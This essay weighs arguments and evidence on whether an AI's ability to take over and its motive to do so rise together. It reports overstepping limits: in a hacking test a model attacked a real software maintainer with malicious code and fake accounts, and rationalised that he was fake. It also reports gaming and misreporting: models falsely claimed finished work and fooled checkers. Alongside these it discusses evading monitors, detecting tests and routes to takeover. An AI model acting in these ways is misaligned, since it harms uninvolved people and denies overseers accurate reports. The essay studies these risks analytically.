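|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Training produces bad goals | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| People correct bad goals in time | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Motive | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.275 |
| Both ability and motive | 0.315 | 0.080 | 0.151 |

Multiplying the average ability by the average motive gives 0.135, while the true joint probability is 0.151, about 12% higher. Ability and motive are therefore positively correlated for this person, even though they think jumps have no effect on the goals that training produces.

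The size of the correlation depends on how well people would use the extra time. If, without a jump, they would correct bad goals in only 20% of cases, motive would be 0.40 instead of 0.20, and the covariance would shrink by four fifths. Soares is pessimistic about how people would use the time. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he predicts that developers who catch an AI planning to kill everyone will retrain it until it no longer seems to be doing so, which may only hide the problem. He thinks AI's help with research might determine whether the final stage lasts three months or three years, but that this matters much less than how well prepared people are when it begins. Carlsmith expects people to have years to work with systems advanced enough to provide real evidence about alignment, with increasing help from AI tools.

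Oversight can also fail without a jump in capability. One participant in the discussion with Collier imagines a humourless overseer monitoring a model that has always been earnest. If the model learns sarcasm, the overseer may not notice that the model's thoughts have changed meaning. Another participant points out that an update could scramble a model's reasoning enough to defeat the monitoring without making the model more capable.

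### Does the case for doom need a jump?

The philosopher Will MacAskill also thinks the book neglects the period just before superintelligence. In a review that *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes at length, he argues that large, sudden leaps in intelligence now look unlikely. AI might take months or years to go from automating AI research to true superintelligence, rather than the days or seconds Yudkowsky had once considered. In that time, people could use huge amounts of AI labour to work on alignment. MacAskill therefore asks whether humans could align a somewhat weaker system, then use it to help align the next one, and so on, rather than whether they could align a superintelligence directly.

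Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research complains that people on the other side of this debate keep switching between saying that something is true and saying that it would be true even if AI improved gradually. Gradual improvement might let researchers see early versions of the important problems in weaker systems, but Shlegeris takes Yudkowsky to be claiming that some crucial problems would not appear in those systems. Collier also credits Shlegeris with the point that continued AI progress will have changed the world a lot by the time anyone builds superintelligence.

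In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, the journalist Jakub Kraus (2025) doesn't see why there should be a clean break between systems weak enough to study safely and the first systems too powerful to stop. He suggests that Yudkowsky and Soares may be assuming that machine intelligence will advance sharply after some threshold, as human intelligence did when our ancestors' brains grew.

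Harms answers that a one-shot test doesn't require a jump. If an asteroid were heading for Earth and we had time for only one attempt to deflect it, our experience with spacecraft would be very useful, but failure would still kill everyone. Similarly, a weak AI that tried to take over and failed might teach us something, but we still wouldn't have experience with an AI that could succeed.

Harms also notes that AI systems too weak to take over may not scheme, because scheming wouldn't advance their goals. The first system able to take over could then be the first to scheme seriously. This would be a threshold effect, in which a smooth rise in ability causes a sudden change in behaviour, possibly without any change in the system's underlying goals.

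Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom MacAskill quotes, distinguishes two claims that Yudkowsky often conflates. Christiano accepts the first, that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, meaning the first time that failure would be unrecoverable. He rejects the second, that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. The first claim requires only a threshold past which failure is unrecoverable, so Harms is right that the danger doesn't depend on a jump in capability. But Collier is right that the claim of near-certain failure needs a further argument, because gradual progress would let people practise on weaker systems. In reply to her, Harms agreed that the book doesn't prove that superintelligence would certainly kill everyone.

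Some participants doubt that there will be a critical try. One compares AI to genetically engineered humans who become a little smarter and stronger with each generation. These humans might gradually take over companies and governments through ordinary careers, without a first "superhuman" whom everyone had to get right. If AI improves this gradually, developers can release imperfect systems and correct their faults in later versions.

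Someone else replied that humanity could pass the point of no return long before AI systems visibly took over. In five years, AI had become so important to the stock market that people in the same discussion cited a likely crash as a cost of banning its development. If this dependence keeps growing, stopping AI could become too expensive well before everyone agrees it is dangerous. AI systems could then gain takeover ability gradually, as people come to rely on them.

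The participants also disagree about whether the story about Sable contains a jump. Collier thinks it does. In the story, Sable's developers let it think for 16 hours using a new technique, and it develops a way of thinking that they can't follow with their monitoring tools. A commenter answers that the story relies on three technical advances, each no more surprising than those that have separated real generations of models. The commenter would put the story at around the 80th percentile of strangeness, given current trends. Whether something is a sharp jump depends on the trend before it, so a measured trend is more useful here than a story.

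### Jumps in earlier technology and in language models

Some other technologies have improved gradually, and others suddenly. Carlsmith cites the research group AI Impacts on powered flight. The first planes, in 1903, flew hundreds of feet, and planes took time to reach the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic. By contrast, the first atomic bombs were thousands of times more powerful than conventional bombs of the same weight.

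Soares argued that what a mind can do rises discontinuously with the quality of its thinking. In Soares's example, someone who understands proteins well enough to get 90% of the way to designing working nanomachines doesn't get nanomachines with 90% of the impact. Carlsmith wasn't convinced, since an almost-working version of a technology is often useful, and early planes and word processors improved steadily. Soares agreed that people who got 90% of the way could do many impressive things, but said they couldn't "90%-save the world".

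Carlsmith found another of Soares's examples more persuasive. Trained software engineers can achieve things in 100,000 hours that six-year-olds can't achieve in a million. If a tenfold increase in a model's size produced a similar difference in the quality of its thinking, developers might cross that gap quickly. This example could describe a sharp jump, unlike the nanomachine example, which describes a threshold effect.

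In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues described abilities that were absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these apparent jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. For example, if a model has to get all ten digits of an answer right to score a point, and its chance of getting each digit right rises from 80% to 95%, its chance of scoring rises from 11% to 60%. Giving credit for each correct digit would show much steadier progress.

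Even when a smooth measure shows no jump in an AI's underlying skill, people may still face a sudden change in the danger. If an AI has to complete ten steps to break into a power company, and one mistake would alert the company, the chance that it completes all ten matters more than its skill at each step.

### The Epoch index and METR's assessment

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, so new models can be compared with the past trend. In a data insight from September 2026, Epoch found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored above the earlier trend and set a record of 174, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

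Five points is about four months of progress at the earlier rate, so the new record is hardly a sharp jump. It also didn't leave one company far ahead. On November 17, eight days after Anthropic released Fable 5.2, Epoch reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's newer model had roughly tied it. However, the leading companies have stronger models that they haven't released, and the gap between those could be larger.

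The evidence for acceleration is better than the evidence for jumps. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent a small team to Anthropic for 11 weeks to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), draws on internal data and about 15 interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

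The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. METR estimates that scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

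According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI, but thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

This looks like an early stage of the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion. But doubling the rate of progress produces two years' worth in one year, not in a week. Suppose progress ran at twice the old rate for a year, four times the old rate for the next year and eight times for the year after. Developers would make 14 years of progress in three years, possibly without any single model being far above the trend. Someone who considers this likely should put more weight on a fast takeoff, even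 if they still doubt there will be a sharp jump.

METR's assessment has important limits. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers progress faster. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed mainly at deciding what research to do. If this kind of judgement improves slowly, it could become the bottleneck that METR didn't find.

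Gradual progress helps only if people recognise when it has become dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of July 15 were low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. So people can disagree about whether AI has crossed a threshold even when they have defined it in advance and progress has been fairly smooth.

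### Theorem proving "just before the end"

In 2021, Soares told Carlsmith that AI able to prove theorems really well would be "a hair's breadth away" from full AGI. He later allowed that some weaker kinds of theorem proving didn't count, but said he would be willing to predict of certain kinds that "this comes just before the end". Recent mathematics makes his prediction worth revisiting.

Since then, AI has proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that in October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central conjecture about which problems are hard even to solve approximately, with a formal version for the proof checker Lean. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof invented a completely new construction. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture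 about prime numbers, followed in November and was also made with AI.

It's hard to believe Soares meant anything more difficult than this. But he didn't specify which kinds of theorem proving he meant or how long "just before" was, so two months without an AI takeover is hardly evidence against him.

His remark also depends on his view that AI might gain the remaining skills very quickly after one or two more key insights. Carlsmith replied that this requires a reason to expect AI to automate human mental work almost all at once, since it might master short tasks well before long ones. Mathematics could be another skill that comes early, because a computer can check the result.

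Kraus notes that Sable, too, can solve the Riemann hypothesis at the start of its story. Yet its developers do no real safety testing, and the world has no meaningful AI regulation. Kraus found it implausible that society would still be so careless by then. By the time AI actually helped prove the hypothesis, METR had spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and the EU had a law regulating advanced AI. People had used some of the time that gradual progress gave them, though that doesn't mean they were well prepared.

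The next few years should test Soares's view better. If AI becomes as good at open-ended research as it is at mathematics within a year or so, he will have been right that the other skills would follow quickly. If it takes much longer, theorem proving will have been a poor sign that AI able to take over was near, and people will have had more time to study capable AI systems before any could do so.

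## Whether pretraining gives models human-like values

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes says that 99% of the explanation for the abilities of the language models of the time, such as writing a correct proof, is that people would write something similar in similar circumstances. If models get their skills by imitating people, they may get human-like motives in the same way, so this belief could change estimates of both takeover ability and takeover motive.

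### How observing becomes doing

Pretraining turns what a model reads directly into what it writes. Byrnes points out that people don't learn this way. Watching a tennis match makes someone better at predicting where the ball will land, but it doesn't teach them to serve. People do imitate each other, but only when something motivates them to. We may take up skateboarding because someone we admire does it, or avoid it because someone we despise does, whereas a pretrained model learns to write like both people.

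People's habits, desires and beliefs shape most of what they write, so a model that predicts human text well probably has to represent them. A model trained on thousands of apology letters learns how to word one, but also what people feel sorry about and how they try to make amends. Byrnes expects that when the model writes as a person would, human-like desires will "come along for the ride".

### The proof example

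Byrnes illustrates the 99% figure with a made-up example in which someone asks a model for a difficult proof. The table shows his guesses for the chance of a correct answer after each stage of training, and how much each stage improves it in orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof afterwards | Improvement | Orders of magnitude | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
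| Random starting network | 10⁻⁵⁰ | | | |
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 10⁴⁷ times | 47 | 95% |
| Training on human or AI feedback | 1% | 10 times | 1 | 2% |
| Training on checkable answers | 30% | 30 times | 1.5 | 3% |

Pretraining supplies 47 of about 49.5 orders of magnitude, or 95%. That is a little below 99%, but Byrnes meant the figures only as a rough guide.

Orders of magnitude are a sensible unit for measuring how much training narrowed down the enormous number of things a model could write. A random network produces gibberish, and pretraining gets rid of nearly all of it. But pretraining's share depends heavily on the starting probability. A longer proof is less likely to come up by chance, and if that chance were 10⁻⁵⁰⁰, pretraining's share would be 99.5%, even with the same later training. If we count percentage points instead, training on checkable answers supplies 29 of the 30. Pretraining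 taught the model what a proof looks like, but a mathematician would find the model useful only after the last stage.

Byrnes concludes that later training mostly selects among patterns that pretraining has already produced, and seldom builds new ones. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) cites evidence on both sides. Guo and colleagues found that models struggled to learn encryption methods that were rare in their pretraining text, whereas Donoway and colleagues found that small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

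Even if Byrnes is right, later training may change a model's motives just by favouring one existing pattern over another. Suppose pretraining leaves a 99% chance that a model would keep behaving well if it could seize power, and a 1% chance that it wouldn't. If later training favours the second possibility by a factor of 30, which is how much the last stage favours correct proofs, its probability rises from 1% to 23%. So pretraining can supply nearly all of a model's skill without determining whether we can trust it.

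### How imitation affects both estimates

If a system mostly imitates people, we'd expect both its abilities and its motives to be close to human ones. It might be a brilliant chemist or a good hacker, but humanity has dealt with many of each. It would probably also share most people's reluctance to steal or kill.

Both expectations weaken as training relies more on methods other than pretraining. As Marks and colleagues note, networks have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone, without seeing any human games. This training didn't limit them to human skill or give them human feelings about losing.

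Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 that imitation will still explain most of what the first very advanced systems do.

| | Imitation dominates | Other training dominates | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Motive | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Both | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.155 |

Multiplying the averages gives 0.125, while the true joint probability is 0.155, about 24% higher. But these figures depend on assuming that imitation limits ability a good deal and makes motives much safer, and there are reasons to doubt both assumptions.

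### Imitators can exceed any one person

Suppose five doctors each diagnose a rare illness correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. A model that learns to give the majority's answer will be right 94% of the time, more often than any of the doctors it imitates. A model is also trained on far more text than anyone could read, and might combine a chemist's knowledge with a hacker's. Its developers can run thousands of copies of it, each working much faster than a person. Even if each copy were only as capable as a person, thousands of them working without sleep toward the same goals could seriously rival a government.

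Predicting text can also take more skill than writing it. A chemist can report a melting point by reading it off an instrument, but a model needs some knowledge of chemistry to predict it.

AI systems have proved theorems that no human had managed to prove, so they clearly aren't limited to the range of human ability in mathematics. But they were probably also trained heavily on problems with checkable answers, so we can't infer from their success how far imitation alone would have taken them.

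Someone who finds these points convincing might raise ability in the table's imitation column from 0.3 to 0.5. Their joint probability would then rise to 0.165, but the correlation would matter less, because the joint probability would be only 10% higher than the product of the averages.

### Human motives include bad ones

Human-like motives aren't necessarily safe. Pretraining text includes ransom notes, propaganda and posts by people who enjoy cruelty, and the people who have seized countries by force had human motives too. Most writers have never had a realistic chance of ruling the world, so their writing is poor evidence of what they would do if they had one. Byrnes also warns that much of the text is fiction or raw data, and that models don't always generalize from it as a person would.

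Fiction about hostile AI might be especially harmful, because a model learns early in post-training (the stages after pretraining) that it is an AI. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic think it will then draw on the AIs in its pretraining data, such as the Terminator. They asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants, and wrote the start of its reasoning, which mentioned hiding a secret goal. The model continued that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example in stories of AI takeover. Anthropic is very unlikely to have rewarded that goal, so the idea almost certainly came from the pretraining data. But the test doesn't show that the model had a secret goal, because the researchers wrote the words about hiding one.

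### Changing what models read about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether such text matters. It compared four small language models (6.9 billion parameters each) that differed only in what their training text said about AI. The first was trained on ordinary web text. The second was trained on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out, including science fiction about evil machines. This filtering removed about 9% of the documents. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% extra AI-written documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

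The test had 4,174 questions, each offering a choice between a good and a bad action. In one, the model has to design its successor and can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The extra documents covered situations like those in about two thirds of the questions. The remaining questions tested whether any effect would carry over to situations the documents didn't cover. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before post-training.

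| Pretraining text | Questions the extra documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of good AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over fully to questions they didn't cover. The bad examples raised the rate of bad actions by only six percentage points on the questions they covered and had no effect on the others. Removing discussion of AI lowered the rate, so ordinary text about AI seems to do some harm, but the results don't suggest that a few more stories about evil machines would make much difference. A model choosing at random would pick the bad action half the time, so the 45% may reflect a weak model's guesses as much as any tendency to misbehave.

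Some of the effect remained after post-training. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training and then instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The ordinary model chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on examples of good behaviour. Surprisingly, the model trained on examples of bad behaviour now chose it less often than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that earlier exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

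Good examples worked nearly as well when they came only at the end of pretraining. One model was trained on them only in the final 1% of pretraining, and another throughout. After post-training, when not instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the first chose the bad action 15% of the time and the second 13%. Developers could therefore improve an existing model cheaply. But the result also suggests that the most recent training has a large effect, and today's leading systems go through a long period of reinforcement learning after pretraining. The experiment included no training on checkable answers, so it didn't test whether the benefit of good examples would survive such training. Tice and colleagues also had the resources for only one run of each kind, and their test was a choice between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well through days of work.

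### Characters a model can play

Marks and colleagues explain how human-like motives could survive later training. They suggest that pretraining teaches a model to simulate a huge range of characters, much as a novelist does, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which users then mainly interact with. On this view, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

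This would explain why one Claude model, while running a vending machine business, told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. It would also explain why models trained to write insecure code can become hostile in general, but don't if the users in the training examples ask for insecure code. Someone who writes insecure code unasked is probably malicious, while someone who writes it on request is just doing what they were asked.

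Some evidence also comes from inside the models. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that strongly controls how misaligned the model becomes after harmful fine-tuning. The same pattern appears when the model reads quotations from morally dubious characters. But Li and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with models instructed to be evil, and their results count against the simplest version of the account.

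If the account is complete, we can estimate takeover motive by judging the Assistant's character, and any dangerous motives should be familiar ones such as ambition or resentment. But Marks and colleagues aren't sure whether the model behind the character also has goals. In one experiment, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message saying that a coin toss would decide whether it got a problem about dice, which the model likes, or a request to plan the poisoning of a city's water, which it strongly dislikes. The message broke off just before the result. The model completed it with the side that led to the dice problem 88% of the time, and with the other side 1% of the time. It was writing the user's words, not the Assistant's, so the Assistant's preferences had somehow affected text outside the Assistant's own turn. The same model before post-training usually gave the two sides about equal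 chances.

In other tests, models behave more like plain text predictors. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem without the usual chat format, it continued the text as if the request were a line in a computer file. They see little sign that models pursue consistent goals outside conversations.

They expect that much more post-training will give models more opportunity to develop goals that don't belong to any character. Post-training grew a lot during 2025, and they hadn't noticed their account becoming less useful, but they didn't measure this.

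### Knowing, expressing and acting on values

A model could know and express human values without acting on them, just as a bank teller might warn new colleagues against stealing and still take money from the till when the rent is due.

Pretraining almost certainly gives models knowledge of human values. Evolution lacked this advantage, since natural selection couldn't make our ancestors desire genetic fitness when they had no concept of it. A pretrained model already has concepts of honesty and harm that later training can build on. Tice and colleagues' questions, like most conversations with chatbots, measure whether a model expresses good values. But takeover motive depends on what a system does when good behaviour stands in the way of a goal it is pursuing. A security incident in July 2026 gave researchers an unusually good opportunity to study this.

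### The July 2026 test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, set several models a hacking exercise in which they had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. AISI found that in 10 of 122 runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

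Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character, so it may have made an honest mistake. That excuse is stronger in four other incidents Anthropic found, because Claude had been wrongly told in its instructions that it had no internet access.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested the excuse by replaying the July incident without a real internet connection. They started the replay just before the model submitted the malicious code, and gave the model a summary of its work so far. The summary included up to 16 added pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model carry on or asked it about the situation.

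With about four additions giving information about a real victim, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But when the researchers let it carry on, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. Someone who cared about the maintainer would have stopped because of the information about the victim, without needing an order.

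Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they answered that an attack would harm real people. For three of them, this gap between answers and behavior nearly disappeared when the question was only whether the maintainer was real, so its size depends partly on the question's wording.

Mythos 5 also reasoned badly about whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, it treated a file showing that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was fake, though many human programmers use one. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was fake, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this motivated reasoning, and think the motive was probably to finish the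 task.

People often rationalise like this, so the failure doesn't show that the model's motives were unlike human ones. It might have learned to rationalise from human text, or later training might have rewarded it for reaching whatever conclusion let it finish the task. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect the later training, but didn't have enough information about it to check. In either case, wanting to finish a task is different from wanting power, though it could lead to a takeover attempt if the task were large enough that control over people would help.

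Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 other simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the other six models each did so in at most 8%. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because 89% of its runs contained a statement that the tool results were fake.

Anthropic's newer models almost never made such an attack. But they also suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Their values may have improved, or they may just have become better at spotting tests.

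When Mythos 5 didn't attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account. Opus 5's reasoning mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. Greater ability would remove Mythos 5's reasons for holding back, but not Opus 5's.

### Are current models already misaligned?

Milder misbehaviour is much more common. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, describes how Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often skipped the hard parts of long, difficult tasks and then claimed to have finished. On very difficult tasks, they quite often cheated without making this clear. Their reports sometimes fooled even another AI checking for that kind of cheating. Yet when asked whether they had completed all the instructions, they typically admitted at once that they hadn't. As in the July test, they answered a direct question correctly but didn't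 act on that answer while working.

Redwood thinks that poorly designed rewards on hard-to-check tasks taught the models to look successful. It doesn't think the models have coherent hostile goals or sabotage their work on purpose. It gave a 70% chance that the problem would become much smaller within a year on tasks like these, but thought it would very likely persist on tasks where even human experts often disagree about whether the work is good.

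Redwood would consider a human colleague who behaved like this pathologically dishonest, but it warns that traits that go together in people don't necessarily go together in AI. If an AI's dishonesty about a report doesn't predict treachery, its kindness in conversation may not predict loyalty either.

Many people, especially at AI companies, think current models are well aligned. Redwood was pushing the models to their limits, and it expects people who work closely with them on ordinary programming to see less misaligned behaviour. Models are friendly in most conversations, and some of their false statements look more like a person misremembering than lying.

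Imitation gives a good reason to take this friendliness seriously. Byrnes points out that people who are nice in writing usually aren't plotting anything, so a model that imitates them will usually stay nice when the situation changes. Training on human approval then removes rude and incoherent behaviour, but it can't distinguish lasting niceness from niceness that would end at the first good opportunity, because the two look the same to whoever is giving the approval. It therefore leaves the proportion of each roughly as it was after pretraining. Byrnes thinks training on results makes the treacherous kind more common, since it rewards whatever works.

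If he is right, friendly behaviour is better evidence about a model that has mostly imitated people than about one that has learned much more from results. It would be almost no evidence about the kind of AI that Byrnes expects to eventually replace language models, because that AI wouldn't learn by imitating human text.

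## Whether the shared beliefs raise both estimates or push them apart

Byrnes expects the AI that replaces language models to depend on a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", a single compact, undiscovered method that underlies general intelligence and would greatly outperform present methods. He thinks this core would make AI both more powerful and harder to align, which is the clearest reason to expect takeover ability and takeover motive to be positively correlated across possible worlds. An argument about how much progress research effort produces suggests a negative correlation. Someone who finds both plausible has to work out how they combine.

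### Why there might be a simple core

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes offers the human brain as proof that such a method exists. The human genome is small, so the instructions for building a brain can't be very complicated, and not much evolution separates us from chimps. Yet humans used this same brain design to invent farming, science and rockets. Byrnes attributes most of this ability to the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which he describes as more or less a single learning method in about 100 million repeating units. Scientists have dozens of theories about how the cortex works. If one of them were correct and complete, he argues, someone could turn it into a program that could found companies and invent new sciences.

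A person who takes the controls of a new kind of remote-controlled robot improves rapidly within a few hours, without needing a research project first. Byrnes expects one future AI design to be just as flexible. He thinks most AI researchers picture something much less flexible. To teach an AI to run a restaurant, they would suggest training it on the emails and files of many restaurant owners, or building a simulated restaurant for it to practise in, though human owners learn the job without either.

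### From a simple core to takeover ability

Byrnes guesses that training a human-level AI of this kind from scratch would take about one gaming graphics card, a thousandth of the computing power that went into language models in 2022. He also guesses that getting from a seemingly irrelevant method to a superintelligent one would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research. The scenario *AI 2027* estimates millions of person-years for the same progress. Byrnes expects it to take at most two years, and it might happen within a single training run.

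The estimate of 0 to 30 person-years is the most surprising of these figures. Byrnes argues that when a method doesn't copy people, developers have to do most of the hard work before the results impress anyone. Language models became useful quickly by imitating human text, but AI with the core would be more like AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Getting such a system to the level of a skilled player takes a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that level takes little more. He thinks anything that could keep the new AI from becoming superintelligent would also keep it from using language or doing useful research, so its developers will have solved the difficult problems by the time it does those things.

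Until then, few people would have reason to notice it. Byrnes compares this to inventing a heat tile, which is progress towards a spaceship but doesn't make aeroplanes fly any better.

Once developers had a human-level system, they could run it faster and make a million cooperating copies. This would be a sharp jump and a fast takeoff, but it wouldn't need an intelligence explosion, because the AI wouldn't have to improve its own design.

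The jump would greatly increase takeover ability, because a sudden superintelligence would find all the opportunities that weaker AI had left unused, such as badly secured computers, easily manipulated people and profitable businesses that nobody has started. Byrnes thinks even five years of widespread, mediocre human-level AI wouldn't use up enough of these opportunities to make much difference. Governments couldn't rely on watching large data centres, because tens of thousands of people would have the hardware to train such a system.

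One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* doubts that intelligence would be enough for a takeover. The commenter argues that chips and robots depend on long supply chains, so an AI that wrecked the human economy would soon run out of both. Byrnes answers that the AI could first steal money, break into most of the world's computers, and hire or trick people into helping, then rebuild slowly from a few solar-powered chips and robots. They disagree about how long an AI would depend on people, which affects its ability to take over even if a simple core of intelligence exists.

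### From a simple core to takeover motive

A simple method wouldn't necessarily give AI bad goals, so Byrnes needs a further argument about motive. He says AI with the core would choose actions for their results instead of imitating people as a language model does. An AI that cares only about results will lie or steal whenever that works, so he expects it to be ruthless by default.

The human brain is evidence that a simple core exists, but also that a mind built on one can be kind. Byrnes thinks people also get their competence from choosing actions for their results, yet most of them aren't ruthless. He takes this as a sign that the problem has a solution, probably in our innate social drives, and he researches how those drives work. His worry makes sense if developers can copy the brain's learning method before they understand its social drives.

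A simple core would also leave people little time to correct bad goals. Byrnes doesn't expect the new AI itself to help much either. He says that by the time it could do useful alignment research, it would need only a bit more trial and error to invent superintelligence, while alignment would still need difficult new ideas.

In early 2026, Byrnes extended the argument about motive to language models. He imagined a data centre full of them working for a hundred years and founding new sciences. With no human text to imitate in those sciences, they would have to keep whatever ideas led to good results. He expects this to wear away the niceness they had learned from people. He doubts that language models can learn this way, but if he is wrong about that and right about its effects, ability and motive would rise together even without a simple core.

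### Objections to the simple core

With billions of dollars at stake, we might expect somebody to have found a simple core by now. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear many years after they become possible. But he points out that people took surprisingly long to put wheels on suitcases, and that researchers were confused about cause and effect in statistics for decades before Judea Pearl and others found an elegant way to handle it. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unsolved in 2025 despite a $1 million prize.

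Byrnes also answers people who expect language models to make the question irrelevant. Some think language models will reach superintelligence before anyone finds the core. Byrnes doesn't believe language models will ever reach it, though he says he won't argue for that and could be wrong. Others think language models will find the core themselves, so that it arrives as part of gradual progress. He expects them to help only as search engines and programming tools do. Even if they did find it, he says, the world would still have to deal with what came next.

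Greenblatt gives the most detailed reply in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, arguing that even if a much better method exists, people will probably find a weak version first, run it on enormous clusters of chips and combine it with language models. Greenblatt expects such a system to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. A simple idea can also take years to develop. A 30-page guide could explain the core of today's language models, but developing them took many years of research. Greenblatt also estimates that AlphaZero would need about 30 to 300 times as much computing power to go from skilled to strongly superhuman play, so even in Byrnes's own example that step takes some effort.

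Greenblatt puts the chance of the most extreme scenario, in which a small team with fewer than 32 top-end AI chips goes from unimpressive AI to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any richer group has built powerful AI, at about 3%. But Greenblatt gives about 10% to AI making a sudden jump, worth at least two years of ordinary progress, before it can fully automate AI research. Someone can therefore reject most of Byrnes's scenario and still take sharp jumps seriously.

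Another commenter argues that because evolution works in small steps that each have to be useful, the brain's method probably combines many separate innovations, perhaps 20. Finding a few of them might give us a weak or very expensive AI, and finding the rest could take years. Someone else replies that inventors also developed the steam engine gradually, but if we took a modern one apart and copied it piece by piece, the copy probably wouldn't run until we added the last piece. This is a good reply if researchers get the core by copying the brain, but a weaker one if they invent it themselves.

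It's also possible that we already have the core. A commenter points out that the methods behind language models are very simple, and that several rival network designs perform about as well as the standard one, which suggests that most of the gains come from scale. The commenter also quotes Millidge as saying that machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". If so, the human brain is no evidence that a much better method remains to be discovered. Byrnes disagrees, and nobody understands the cortex well enough to settle the matter.

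### The Riemann hypothesis is no longer unsolved

On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and that independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several checking programs. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson recalls that someone at a dinner the night before the announcement asked him whether AI would need several more years, and he replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more.

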